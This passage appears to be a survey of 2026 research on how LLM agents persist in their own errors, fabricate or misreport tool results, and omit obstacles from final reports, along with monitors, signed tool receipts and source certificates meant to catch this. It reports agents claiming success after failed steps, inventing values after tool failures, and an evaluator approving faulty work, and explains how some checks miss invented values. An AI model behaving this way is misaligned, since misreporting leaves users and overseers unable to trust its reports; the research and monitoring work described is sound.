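The experiment shows how long a wrong number can last when each step depends on the line before. The task partly explains this persistence, because the obvious way to keep a counter is to add one to the previous number. The result therefore doesn't show that the model gave its own text more weight than other evidence.

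A single correction was much less reliable than a repeated one. In a further test, Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every message, which alone made the counter fail in 15 of 20 runs. No run failed when the correct count also appeared before every message, but 19 failed when neutral text of the same length replaced the count. In another version, the correct count appeared only once, just after the first error. Of the 15 runs that made an error, eight then stayed correct for at least five steps, but four of those later failed again. In five others, the count was never correct again.

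This is a problem for harnesses that append a correction but leave the original mistake in place to preserve the prompt cache. The model may continue from the mistake despite the correction. Repeating the correction helps, but Serval's reminders came from a program that already had the right count, and agents in real use rarely have such a program.

A model's own text can also be a good place to keep information. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model used a chain of 196 dependent tool calls to work through MD5, a calculation that reduces a file to a short fingerprint. If each step had independently been 99% accurate, the chance of finishing without a mistake would have been 14%. The researchers present their result as evidence against pessimism about compounding errors, though they had to repeat basic operations and compare the answers to make the arithmetic reliable. Serval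 points out that the model did make mistakes about which round of the calculation it was in, which it had to infer because it wasn't writing the number down.

### The same error in two places

A model may leave an error in its own text because it can't recognise the error, or because it doesn't use knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these possibilities by putting identical errors in the model's reply and in the user's message. In one example, the user asked for 1 + 1, and a program started the model's reply with "The answer is 3." The model continued from there and ended its turn without correcting the error. When the user's message contained both the question and the wrong answer, the model explained that the answer is 2.

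The full benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths problems with planted reasoning errors, and 448 harder problems with errors that models had really made. Tsui measures the gap between the two versions as a *blind spot*:

```
blind spot = 1 - (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply)
                 / (accuracy when the error is in the user's message)
```

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error, but 20% of the time after its own, has a blind spot of 75%, which is the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot across 14 open models that don't reason before answering was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models that could be tested this way, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

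The models evidently had much of the knowledge they needed to correct the errors. When Tsui added "Wait" after the planted error, as the start of the model's continuation, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average, even though the word doesn't indicate what the error is. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

### Training data and role tags as causes

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. These are mostly polished answers, because people prefer to write and read them. In five common datasets of this kind, the typical example contained no words such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

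Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning datasets, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. Fewer than 2% of these examples were about maths, but the model still became better at correcting maths errors. It probably learned a habit of going back over its work, since the examples contained little new mathematical knowledge.

The role tag seems to have an effect of its own. Tsui compared two small models' internal activity when the error was in their own reply and when it was in the user's message, and found a consistent difference. Shifting the activity towards the user-message pattern made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies. Adding "Wait" hardly changed the activity in this direction, so there appear to be at least two ways to trigger a correction.

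However, the two versions of the test differ in more than the role. The model starts a new reply when the error is in the user's message, but when the error is in its own reply, it has to continue text that may already look finished. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these effects.

The 64.5% figure also doesn't estimate how often models miss their own mistakes in normal use. Tsui separately tested models on their own uncorrected errors. When these errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to find the rest, wherever they appeared. Many real mistakes come from missing knowledge, and moving an error to a user's message can help only when the model already has the knowledge to find it.

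In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with an agent's thoughts. They kept a wrong claim byte-for-byte identical and changed only its label, from the agent's own thought to an outside source such as a user message or a memory. Models explicitly corrected the relabeled claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often, and the increase was statistically significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject.

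This seems to conflict with Bronder's experiment, in which Claude relied on a false colour code more often when it came from a tool than when it appeared in Claude's own message. The results may differ because Chen and colleagues used subjects such as maths and logical deduction, where a model can check a claim by working it out, while Claude had no way to check the colour code. Attributing a claim to an outside source may make a model more likely to check it, or to accept it if checking is impossible.

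### Do reasoning models escape the problem?

On Tsui's test, reasoning models had small or negative blind spots. The clearest comparison is Qwen3-32B, which can run with thinking on or off. After an error in its own reply, it reached the right answer 4.5% of the time without thinking and 89.4% with it. With thinking off, adding "Wait" raised the rate to 79.3%. But a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning still had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial questions.

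These results are consistent with Qwen3's resistance to self-conditioning. But both tests use problems with a definite answer, so the model can check its earlier output by working out the answer again, which it often can't do in a conversation.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 wrote new replies to the users' messages with the earlier exchanges in its context, and a second model labelled the results. In 14.3% of the 729 replies, something from an earlier answer had carried over and made the new one worse. Most often, the reply followed the content or style of an earlier answer when the user had asked for something different. In one example, a user asked for code that used the UMAP method, then asked for t-SNE instead. The new code kept a UMAP setting, which introduced a bug.

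The researchers then replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length. All 96 of the faults they retested disappeared, so the length of the context hadn't caused them. The test can show little else, because a fault can't carry over from an answer that has been removed. The original answers also came from the recorded conversations, so GPT-5.2 was relying on text that was only presented as its own. It seems to have accepted the text as its own, since in one reply to the filler it apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier messages.

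Huang and colleagues found that replacing each earlier answer with a one-sentence summary often maintained or improved the quality of new replies. Many of the users' messages needed little of the history, and 36.4% of those in the sample made sense with no earlier message at all. The steps in a long agent run are unlikely to be as independent of earlier steps.

### Correcting the history

A developer might remove mistakes from an agent's history in case they cause more, but this doesn't undo any changes the mistakes have already made outside the context. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the history improves but the outside state doesn't, in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*.

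The researchers used a benchmark in which an agent fills in a grid, for example by choosing a meal or a venue for each slot in a weekly plan. They took 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value and restarted each from the same point with four different histories. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued the runs. The score is the share of correct values at the end among the next few slots that still needed work.

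| History given to the model | Slots correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful information | 51% |
| Unedited, plus a note identifying the mistake and giving the right value | 66% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 44% |

The plan itself contained the wrong value in all four cases. The last two histories both included the right value, so having it in the context wasn't enough. The note marked the slot as still needing a fix, while the rewritten history made it look finished. Models may use the history to work out what is left to do. That can't be the whole explanation, because about two-thirds of the loss from the rewritten history was in slots that the edit didn't mention, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no mechanism for this.

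The helpful note is hard to produce in practice because someone has to know the right value. In a separate test, a note that identified the wrong entry without giving a replacement had no clear effect. A false clean record arises more easily, because a harness can create one whenever it compacts a failed step into a completed one. Agents also create these records themselves: in 393 of the 1,074 original runs that ended with the agent declaring the task done, the plan held a wrong value that the agent's own record showed as successfully set.

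### Separating the maker from the judge

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rate actions more favorably when the actions are presented as their own. A natural remedy is to have a separate run of the model review the work without the history of how it was produced.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this remedy with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of the model's own work: ten Python functions, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors, for a total of 150. The model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

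| Reviewer | What it could read | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| New session | the work alone | 28.6% |
| Same session | the whole history | 27.1% |
| New session | the work and the original request | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | the whole history and the first review | 21.7% |

The F1 score combines the share of planted errors that a reviewer found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error. In the new session with the work alone, the reviewer found 27.1% of the planted errors, and 31.5% of its findings matched one.

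The new session did significantly better than a second review in the same session, but its 1.5-point lead over a single review in the same session wasn't significant. The experiment therefore supports starting a new session when the work needs a second review, but it doesn't show that the model's history made its first review worse.

Even this comparison has problems. The same-session reviewers wrote in Korean, like the original work, while the new sessions wrote in English. The scoring program compared the findings with Korean text, so it may have scored the English reviews too low. Song also excluded one of the three runs of the single same-session review, because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file and there was no raw output to check them against. With that run included, the new session would have been significantly better than all three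 alternatives.

A new session removes the history, but it uses the same model with the same gaps in its knowledge, and a reviewer is more useful the more its errors differ from the writer's. When a new session reviewed the draft of Song's own paper, it found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that didn't match the tables. But it missed invented or incorrect author names in 7 of the paper's 15 references, which another session found later. Song suggests that models tend not to question citations because they can't verify them without outside tools.

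In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its agents had confidently praised their own work even when a person would have found it mediocre, especially in design, where no simple test can determine quality. Anthropic added a separate agent, the *evaluator*, which judged the application by opening it in a browser and clicking through it as a user would. The evaluator's criticisms went back to the agent writing the code.

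Anthropic asked a single agent and a larger system with an evaluator to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in the game didn't respond to the controls. The larger system produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost. This is one example judged by its developer, and the larger system also had a planning agent and divided the work into stages, so the improvement can't all be credited to the evaluator. The evaluator's bug reports are better evidence that it helped, since they described specific faults in a running program.

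In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. Anthropic's developer read its logs for judgements that a person would disagree with and rewrote its instructions over several rounds. Anthropic found this much easier than making the original agent critical of its own work. The improvement therefore depended on a person's standards as well as on having a separate evaluator.

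The original system used Claude Opus 4.5. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic moved the evaluator to the end of the build and found it unnecessary for tasks the new model could do reliably by itself, but still useful for harder ones. When the agents built a music production program, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without capturing sound from the microphone.

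## Faulty, partial and invented tool results

Anthropic's evaluator could correct the coding agent because the browser showed what the program did. Tools don't always return such clear evidence. A service may be down, a file may be locked, or a query may return half the rows with no error message. Researchers have broken tools on purpose to see what agents tell their users.

Three faults can put a false figure in an agent's answer. Suppose the temperature in Turin is really 11 °C.

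| Fault | Example | Source of the false figure |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting a bad result | The weather service's thermometer is broken and shows 20 °C, and the agent repeats it | the weather service |
| Inventing a result | The service returns nothing, and the agent reports a reading of 14 °C | the model |
| Misreporting a good result | The service returns 11 °C, and the agent reports 14 °C | the model, although the context holds the right figure |

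Inventing a result is the clearest case of self-referential justification, since the model's guess is the only basis for the 14 °C. Trusting a bad result is self-referential only if a model wrote that result. A misreported figure is self-justified for a user who sees only the answer, but the correct result is still in the context, so a program could compare the two.

Published rates often combine these faults under one name, such as "fabrication", so it matters what each study counted.

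### Breaking one tool per run

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave agents 30 tasks on a system with real files, databases and a small web server, and planned one tool fault for each run. The fault might be a refused permission, a timeout or a result with some rows missing. Every task had another route to the answer. Four agents completed 2,100 runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the known correct one.

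| Agent's model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |

An answer counts as fabricated here if it asserts a wrong or unsupported value. Honest failures include answers that report the data as unavailable and runs that end without a result. A high recovery rate didn't guarantee honesty about failures, since Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered nearly as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated answers more than three times as often. None of the four models was among the strongest of late 2026.

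The kind of fault made a large difference:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one run, the tool returned only half the rows of a table. The agent added those rows correctly but took them for the whole table, reporting "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00" when the true total was $48,750. The agent trusted an incomplete result, although the study counts this as fabrication.

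A second experiment varied only what the tool returned, keeping the task and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it explicitly refused. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a refusal. Llama-3.1-8B fabricated almost as often after a refusal (33%) as with partial data (37%), so the partial data explains little of its fabrication.

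Kaynar and colleagues found that the type of fault accounts for 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model for 3.8%. These figures support their conclusion that the fault matters more than the model, but most of the variation must come from something else, such as the tasks or chance.

The 38.3% figure probably understates the danger of partial data. In 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, it changed nothing, often because the tool's result couldn't lose rows, for example because it had only one. This suggests that an agent can reduce the risk by asking a database for the total, which comes back as a single row, instead of fetching every row and adding them up, since some rows could be lost without the agent noticing.

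Whether agents failed honestly after being refused permission also depended partly on the harness, which stopped them from changing a file's permissions. When the researchers lifted that block, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct recovery from this fault rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. Outside an experiment, though, someone may have locked the file for a reason.

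### Silent ingestion

On faults that persisted, agents that retried a visibly failing call at most once fabricated 20.7% of the time, compared with 7.0% for agents that retried at least three times. This suggests that agents fabricate for some reason other than running low on steps after repeated retries. The comparison slightly favors the agents that retried more, because a run that uses up all its steps without answering counts as an honest failure.

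Kaynar and colleagues call their explanation *silent ingestion*. The agent accepts damaged data as valid on first reading, doesn't retry or mention a problem, and builds its answer on that data. In 554 of the 609 runs where partial or malformed data occurred, the agent repeated the affected call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. Repeating the call would have returned the same damaged data, so the agent had to suspect the result and look for another source.

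Written reasoning seems to reduce fabrication by giving agents a chance to notice that a result looks incomplete. When agents wrote only actions, without reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and with partial data it rose from 38% to 52%. Correct recovery hardly changed, at 45.6% with reasoning and 45.5% without, so the extra fabrications replaced honest failures.

Telling agents to report missing data and never make up a value helped mainly when the fault was obvious. It cut fabrication after a refused permission from 15% to 6%. With partial data, an agent can report the gap only if it notices it, and the fabrication rate went from 38% to 40%.

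### Errors marked "ok"

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on looking up facts, such as a bank balance, in a fictional company's systems. The tool never returned a usable value, and the experiments varied whether its result indicated the failure.

When instructed to base its answer on the tool's value, the model gave no dishonest answers if the result had the status "error". If the status was "ok" but the value read "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of its answers were dishonest. An answer counted as dishonest if it asserted a value the result couldn't support or gave a false reason for refusing, such as a nonexistent policy. Repeating a corrupted value also counted as fabrication, although an answer like "The current balance is #Zx!!" wouldn't fool anyone.

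When Sethi and colleagues cut off tool results before the requested value, models gave dishonest answers only 3.5% of the time. In the revenue example, the remaining rows were enough to produce a plausible total. This difference may explain why the rate was so low even though another test found partial data to be the most dangerous fault. Missing data seems to do the most harm when the model can still produce an answer from what remains.

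The researchers also read the prompts that nine agent frameworks give the model, and none specified what to do when a tool fails. They then required the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` on the line before its answer. This cut dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87%. Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a way to declare failure, cut them only to 6.5%.

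The status line adds little overhead, and a program can read it. But every result in the test was unusable, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the line makes a model reject good data. The line would probably also help less with the revenue table, where the model had no sign that the retrieval had failed.

### Checking the answer before the user reads it

Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that can send an answer back to the agent. Their early version asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. The later version uses ordinary code wherever it can, in a cascade of four checks:

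1. *Grounding.* A program extracts the main values in the answer and rejects the answer if none of them appears in any tool result.
2. *Restating.* If the answer contains no value to check, the program asks the agent to restate its result.
3. *Recomputing.* For a sum, average or count, the program repeats the calculation from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects a mismatch. It does this before the grounding check can reject anything, because a correct total need not appear in any tool result.
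4. *Drift.* A language model checks only whether the answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked.

After a rejection, the agent may revise its answer once. With the full monitor, correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

The improvement can't be attributed to the cascade alone, because the monitor also used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, to follow each run after the first error and give the agent up to five corrections. With the drift check turned off, correct recovery was 54.7% and fabrication was 13.4%, but the study doesn't separate the effect of the other three checks from that of the stronger model's advice. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication fell by 6.9 points, but its correct recovery also fell, by 5.7 points.

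The cascade can't catch the false revenue total, because the program would add up the same incomplete rows, get 32,000 and approve the answer. With partial data, the full monitor lowered fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of those 324 runs, because its supervision starts only after an error has appeared.

The grounding check can also miss invented values, because it rejects an answer only if *none* of the main values appears in a tool result. If an agent has a real reading of 9 °C for Leeds and an invented 14 °C for Turin, the answer "14 °C against 9 °C" passes. A guess also passes if the agent wrote it to a file and read it back, because it then appears in a tool result.

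### A correct result for the wrong city

A tool can also work correctly but return a result for the wrong input. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) compared 1,085 pairs of runs. In each pair, a model did the same task twice with simulated tools, once normally and once with a wrong value in its first tool call. The harness replaced the value after the model had written the call. For example, it changed London to Manchester, so the weather tool returned a result for Manchester.

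This one change raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the altered run called at least one tool and all its calls were valid, the error rate was 26.3% without the change and 71.0% with it. This larger gap is weaker evidence of cause because the pairs were selected by what the altered run did.

In 286 pairs, the model was right in the normal run and wrong in the altered one. In 157 of these, it never repeated the call with the right value. The agents trusted a bad result from an outside tool. The error was also unusually hard to notice, because the call they had written was correct in nearly all of the 157 cases.

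A panel of three language models judged the same pairs and found an increase of only 2.5 points. There were two main reasons:

- The judges compared each answer with a stored reference that described the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and didn't contain the correct temperature. An answer with another city's temperature could still fit the description.
- They marked most answers wrong even without the change, at 67.2% in the normal runs and 69.7% in the altered ones. That left few answers that could turn from right to wrong.

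Gurram instead used a program that recalculated what the tools should have returned and compared these results with the calls, their effects and the answer. Human judges had the same difficulty as the models. Three people labelled a sample of answers using the stored references, and the program's verdict differed from their majority verdict on 18 of the 85 answers it could check. The recalculated results supported the program in 16 of these cases and the people in none, with two unclear, so a better judge would not have helped much without the correct tool results.

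### Answers written before the tool runs

Gurram also counted how often agents reported results without running any tool. Across 13 models, the rate ranged from zero (GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B) to 42.5% (Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B), with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 38.5%. These are minimum rates, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a model judge flagged.

The harness caused much of this. It used the plain-text format, without a stop sequence to end the model's output after a call, and looked for a final answer first:

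```
output = model(context)
if output has a final answer: return it and stop
if output has a tool call:    run it and append the result
```

Suppose the model requests the weather in Turin and then, in the same output, writes a final answer of 14 °C. The harness returns the answer and never runs the tool. The seven-line loop at the start of this account would have run the tool, because that loop stops only when the output contains no tool call. Of the commercial models' altered runs, 469 ended without running a tool. In 462 of those, the model had written both a call and a final answer in one output.

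Here the model requests a lookup and then invents the result, so its answer looks like the outcome of that lookup even though no tool returned anything. A harness can prevent this by stopping the output after the call, using structured tool calls, or rejecting any final answer that follows a call the harness hasn't run. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in Gurram's harness and in 93.5% with structured calls.

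Simulated tools don't seem to be the reason models give confident answers without a successful tool call. In a separate test with 320 pairs of runs, four OpenAI models did this in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% of runs with real ones.

Most of the 13 models, which included GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and several Qwen2.5 models, were old by late 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents. The harness also didn't give the models the tools' argument schemas, which led to many invalid calls. When it did, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in normal runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. However, the harness's flaw of accepting an answer before running the requested tool doesn't depend on a model's age, and other programs could have it too.

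A model that invents tool results instead of running the tool can look robust to altered tool calls. Changing the city in the first tool call barely affected Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose error rate was about 95% with or without the change, because the model seldom made a call that could be altered. An earlier version of the study had credited it with rejecting 95% of the altered values.

A simple monitor did little to help. It withheld an answer after two tool errors, or if the answer contained a number that appeared in no tool result. On GPT-4o-mini's checkable tasks, it withheld 186 answers. The same model without the monitor got 100 of those tasks wrong, fewer than the 130 expected if the monitor had chosen which answers to withhold at random. The number check worked badly partly because it treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported values. Kaynar and colleagues' cascade starts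 from a similar idea, but it recalculates totals and lets the agent revise its answer.

### Calls that assume something false

The term "hallucinated tool call" suggests a call the model never made, but Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, use it for a real request with a false assumption. A coding agent might try to run `reproduce.py` when no such file exists, or import a function from a library that doesn't contain it. In their notation, slightly simplified:

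```
H(a, s) = { p : action a assumes p, and p is false in state s }
```

The state `s` includes the files, installed packages and current directory. A call counts as hallucinated if the set `H` contains at least one false assumption.

The researchers examined 4,398 runs of SWE-agent and confirmed 9,595 such calls, about 8% of the total. They occurred in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. Recovering from one took a median of three further steps and 22,400 tokens. In 30.3% of the cases the researchers could trace, the agent never successfully retried the call.

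A false assumption in a request is less dangerous than a false result, because the computer usually returns an accurate error message. That message is good evidence from outside the agent's own output, and the agent loses mostly time. Trying a likely file name may sometimes be a reasonable way to find out whether the file exists.

StateMirror looks for these mistakes before the harness runs the call. It extracts the assumptions from the command or code and checks them against the project without using a language model. On 2,508 labelled calls from failed runs, 94% of its warnings were correct, and it caught 72% of the bad calls. In a live test on 79 tasks where such calls had occurred, it cut running time by 15.8% and token use by 11.8% without reducing the number of tasks solved. But it checks only that the things a call refers to exist, so a call about Manchester would pass even if the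 user meant London.

### Obstacles left out of the final report

Agents can also receive accurate evidence that their work has failed and report success anyway. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to organise research files in a *hub*, a feature that the file-storage service Box had opened to programs in July 2025. Without documentation for hubs, the model tried an older feature called collections and got an empty response. It then listed the collections, found only "Favorites", and reported the task as complete. When given the documentation, it created the hub, added the files and checked the contents.

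The list of collections was accurate, but it did not show that the model's attempt had worked. The model therefore misreported an accurate result when it claimed success, and a user who believed the claim would be relying only on the model's word.

Frontier models can mislead users in a less obvious way, by not mentioning obstacles that blocked their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

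OpenAI treats this kind of behavior as a form of deception. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a test with a broken search tool under "Avoiding Deceptive Interactions with Users". An omission can mislead a user even if the model did not aim to deceive. The model might just have learned to write short final messages about what it achieved.

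Omissions are also hard to catch by checking an answer's values. Suppose a user asks for a summary of three contracts, but one file is missing and the agent summarizes the other two without mentioning the missing one. Every sentence and figure in the summary may match a tool result, but the user, relying only on the agent's message, believes it covers all three contracts. The error that would correct this belief is in a tool result the user may never read.

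## Recording and checking where a claim came from

A user could discover that the summary of three contracts covers only two by tracing each sentence to its source file and finding that none came from the third. This is hard to do with ordinary logs, which list the tool calls and the final answer but don't link the answer's sentences to the results that support them. Several proposals from 2026 would record more, by labelling tools, signing records of calls, certifying data sources or linking sentences to tool results. They catch different unsupported claims, but none would detect that a tool result is itself wrong, such as a reading from a broken thermometer.

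### Labels for tools

Romanchuk and Bondar propose that developers label each tool as an observer, a computation or a generator, so that the harness can keep generators' results out of the set of observations. The agent would still receive "Low risk" from `risk_expert`, but as an opinion. In their sample code, a result gets "strong" status only if the tool is an observer and a status field reads "confirmed", but the code does not specify who confirms the result.

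Labels add almost no overhead while the agent runs, but they help only if the model or a program acts on them, and Romanchuk and Bondar report no test of that. The closest evidence is an experiment by Jiao and colleagues, in which four weaker models treated claims correctly after receiving a correct verdict on where each one came from. A label for a whole tool is much less specific than a verdict on each claim, and some tools don't fit any class well.

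A database query can return an agent's own guess as if it were an observation. Suppose an agent guesses that a customer prefers email and saves the guess in the customer's record. The next day, a query returns the guess with the same label as the customer's address, which a clerk copied from a signed form. To distinguish the two, the database would have to record who wrote each entry and on what basis.

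Search engines have the same problem, and it is harder to fix. One search can return both a weather station's measurements and an article that a model wrote from memory, and for many such results the only accurate label for their source would be "unknown".

Speech recognisers raise a different difficulty. Many of them are neural networks that generate text, so a strict reading would class them as generators, and a transcript could never count as evidence of what a caller said. Yet a recogniser can also mishear a word or write fluent sentences over a silence, so accepting everything it writes would be a mistake too. A more useful test than how the tool works is whether its result would have been different if the facts had been different. Suppose a recogniser writes "fifty" 95% of the time when a doctor says "fifty", and 2% of the time when the doctor says "fifteen". Seeing "fifty" in the transcript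 multiplies the odds that the doctor said it, rather than "fifteen", by:

```
0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5
```

A language model that guesses Turin's temperature from memory would write the same figure on a warm day and a cold one. The likelihood ratio between warm and cold is therefore 1, so the reply gives no evidence about today's temperature.

A single reply from a vision model can contain different kinds of claims, so one label for the tool won't fit all of them. If the model reads a pressure gauge in a photograph, its answer depends on the position of the needle. If it adds that the pump will probably fail soon, that is an opinion. It may also describe a part of the pump that is out of view, because such pumps usually have that part.

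The label therefore belongs on each result, and sometimes on each claim within a result. Romanchuk and Bondar suggest marking results as observed or inferred as future work, but they don't develop a system for deciding which is which. A harness could at least record the information it has, such as which model read an image and what question it answered. A label for the whole tool would still be a sensible default, especially when the tool is a language model with no access to outside information.

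### Signed records of tool calls

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* describes a system in which the harness writes a receipt for every tool call. A *hash*, in the list below, is a short fingerprint of a text, which changes if anyone alters the text. A receipt for an email search looks like this:

```
id             a unique identifier for this call
tool_name      email_search
input_hash     fingerprint of the arguments
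output_hash    fingerprint of the raw result
result_count   3
facts          sender: Alice, subject: Deadline update
timestamp_ms   the time of the call
duration_ms    150
signature      a code computed from the receipt with a secret key
```

The model receives the tool's result and the receipt's identifier, but not the key, so it can't forge a receipt for a call that never ran. It then writes its answer and tags each claim with its kind of support and the receipt it relies on. A program compares the claims with the receipts. If the answer mentions three emails from Alice, the count in the receipt must be three. If it says no emails matched, the count must be zero. If it says Alice seems worried, the program checks only that her emails exist and labels the claim as an inference.

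The program relies on the model to supply the tags, which Claude did about 92% of the time, GPT-4 88% and open-weight models 85%. It treats an untagged answer as unsupported, but can still catch some errors, such as a wrong count.

The test used 1,800 scenarios in four languages, of which 1,200 contained one planted error and 600 contained none.

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A call that never ran | 94.2% |
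| "No results" when there were some | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a fact | 82.3% |
| A web source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The system raised a false alarm on 4% of the error-free answers and added about 12 milliseconds per response. The reported overall detection rate is 91%, but each type of error appeared equally often, so the overall rate should be the average of the table's six rows, about 87%. The test also used only planted errors, such as changing three emails to five, and agents' own mistakes may be harder to spot.

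The signature also leaves part of the receipt unprotected. The printed formula includes only the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time, although according to the description of the system, changing the result count would invalidate the signature. Anyone who could edit a stored receipt could therefore change the count or the extracted facts without breaking the signature. Keeping the raw result would solve this, because a program could check it against its hash and recount the results.

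A receipt proves that a call ran and returned a certain result, but not that the result is true. The weather service's false 20 °C would get a valid receipt, and so would the reply from `risk_expert`. A user might then see "the expert tool rates the move as low-risk" marked "Fully Verified". The label would be correct about what the tool returned, but it would not be evidence about the database move. In the test, 98.7% of fully verified claims were true, and most of the exceptions came from wrong tool data. That percentage would be lower with less reliable tools. Claims with no tool evidence were still true 71.2% of the time, so a missing receipt is a reason to check a claim rather than reject it.

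Receipts could also help with the missing contract. The harness would have issued one for the failed attempt to open the file, and the program can list receipts that are not cited in the answer. But a long run may contain hundreds of calls that don't need to be cited, so someone would need a rule for picking out the failures that matter.

The title refers to *zero-knowledge proofs*, a more computationally demanding alternative to receipts. Such a proof can show that a particular model produced a particular output, but it can take minutes to generate, and a model that runs exactly as intended can still produce a false answer. With receipts, the key that checks a signature can also create one, so an outside auditor has to trust the company that holds the key.

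Several people have drafted competing formats for such records, so a developer who wanted to adopt receipts would have to choose among them. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) describes a receipt that records who delegated the call and whether it succeeded, and that the caller can also sign. *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026) includes a receipt for an agent's attempt to use a forbidden tool.

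### Certificates for data sources

Bondar's draft on warrant certificates proposes certifying the organisations that supply data. The idea comes from web security, where a certificate authority confirms that a server belongs to a certain bank without checking whether the bank's pages are accurate. Under the proposal, an authority would audit a source, such as a medicines regulator's database, and issue a certificate for the source's field of expertise. Certificates should last at most a year, and renewal requires another audit.

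Each query then goes through four steps:

1. The agent sends the query with a new random number.
2. The source signs the query, its response, the time, the random number and the agent's identity together.
3. A program that stands between the agent and every outside source checks the signature and the certificate.
4. That program logs the exchange and either passes the response to the agent or rejects it. A rejected response never enters the context.

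The random number prevents anyone from presenting an old response as a new one. The source signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An auditor could therefore verify the log without being able to forge it.

The draft defines four levels of protection. Level 0 keeps no record, level 1 logs each source and response, level 2 adds signatures, and level 3 requires all traffic to pass through the checking program. It recommends level 3 for medical decisions, legal research and financial trading, and level 0 for exploratory research.

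Requiring a certificate would have stopped the reply from `risk_expert`, unless a certified source had used a language model to produce it and the auditors had missed this. But a certificate guarantees very little about content. For example, a certified weather service would sign the broken thermometer's reading. Bondar says the design also doesn't address a source answering outside its field, an authority colluding with a source, or the agent's own reasoning errors. And it gives no warrant to anything without a valid certificate, which would exclude most of the web.

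An agent that can write to a certified source may later get its own claim back with a valid signature. Besides barring agents from writing to these sources, Bondar suggests either assigning no warrant when an agent reads back what it wrote or having people review the agent's entries before anyone can query them. The no-warrant rule, as worded, applies only when the agent that wrote an entry queries it, so another agent in the same team could receive that entry with full warrant. Teams of sub-agents would need a rule that covers the whole team.

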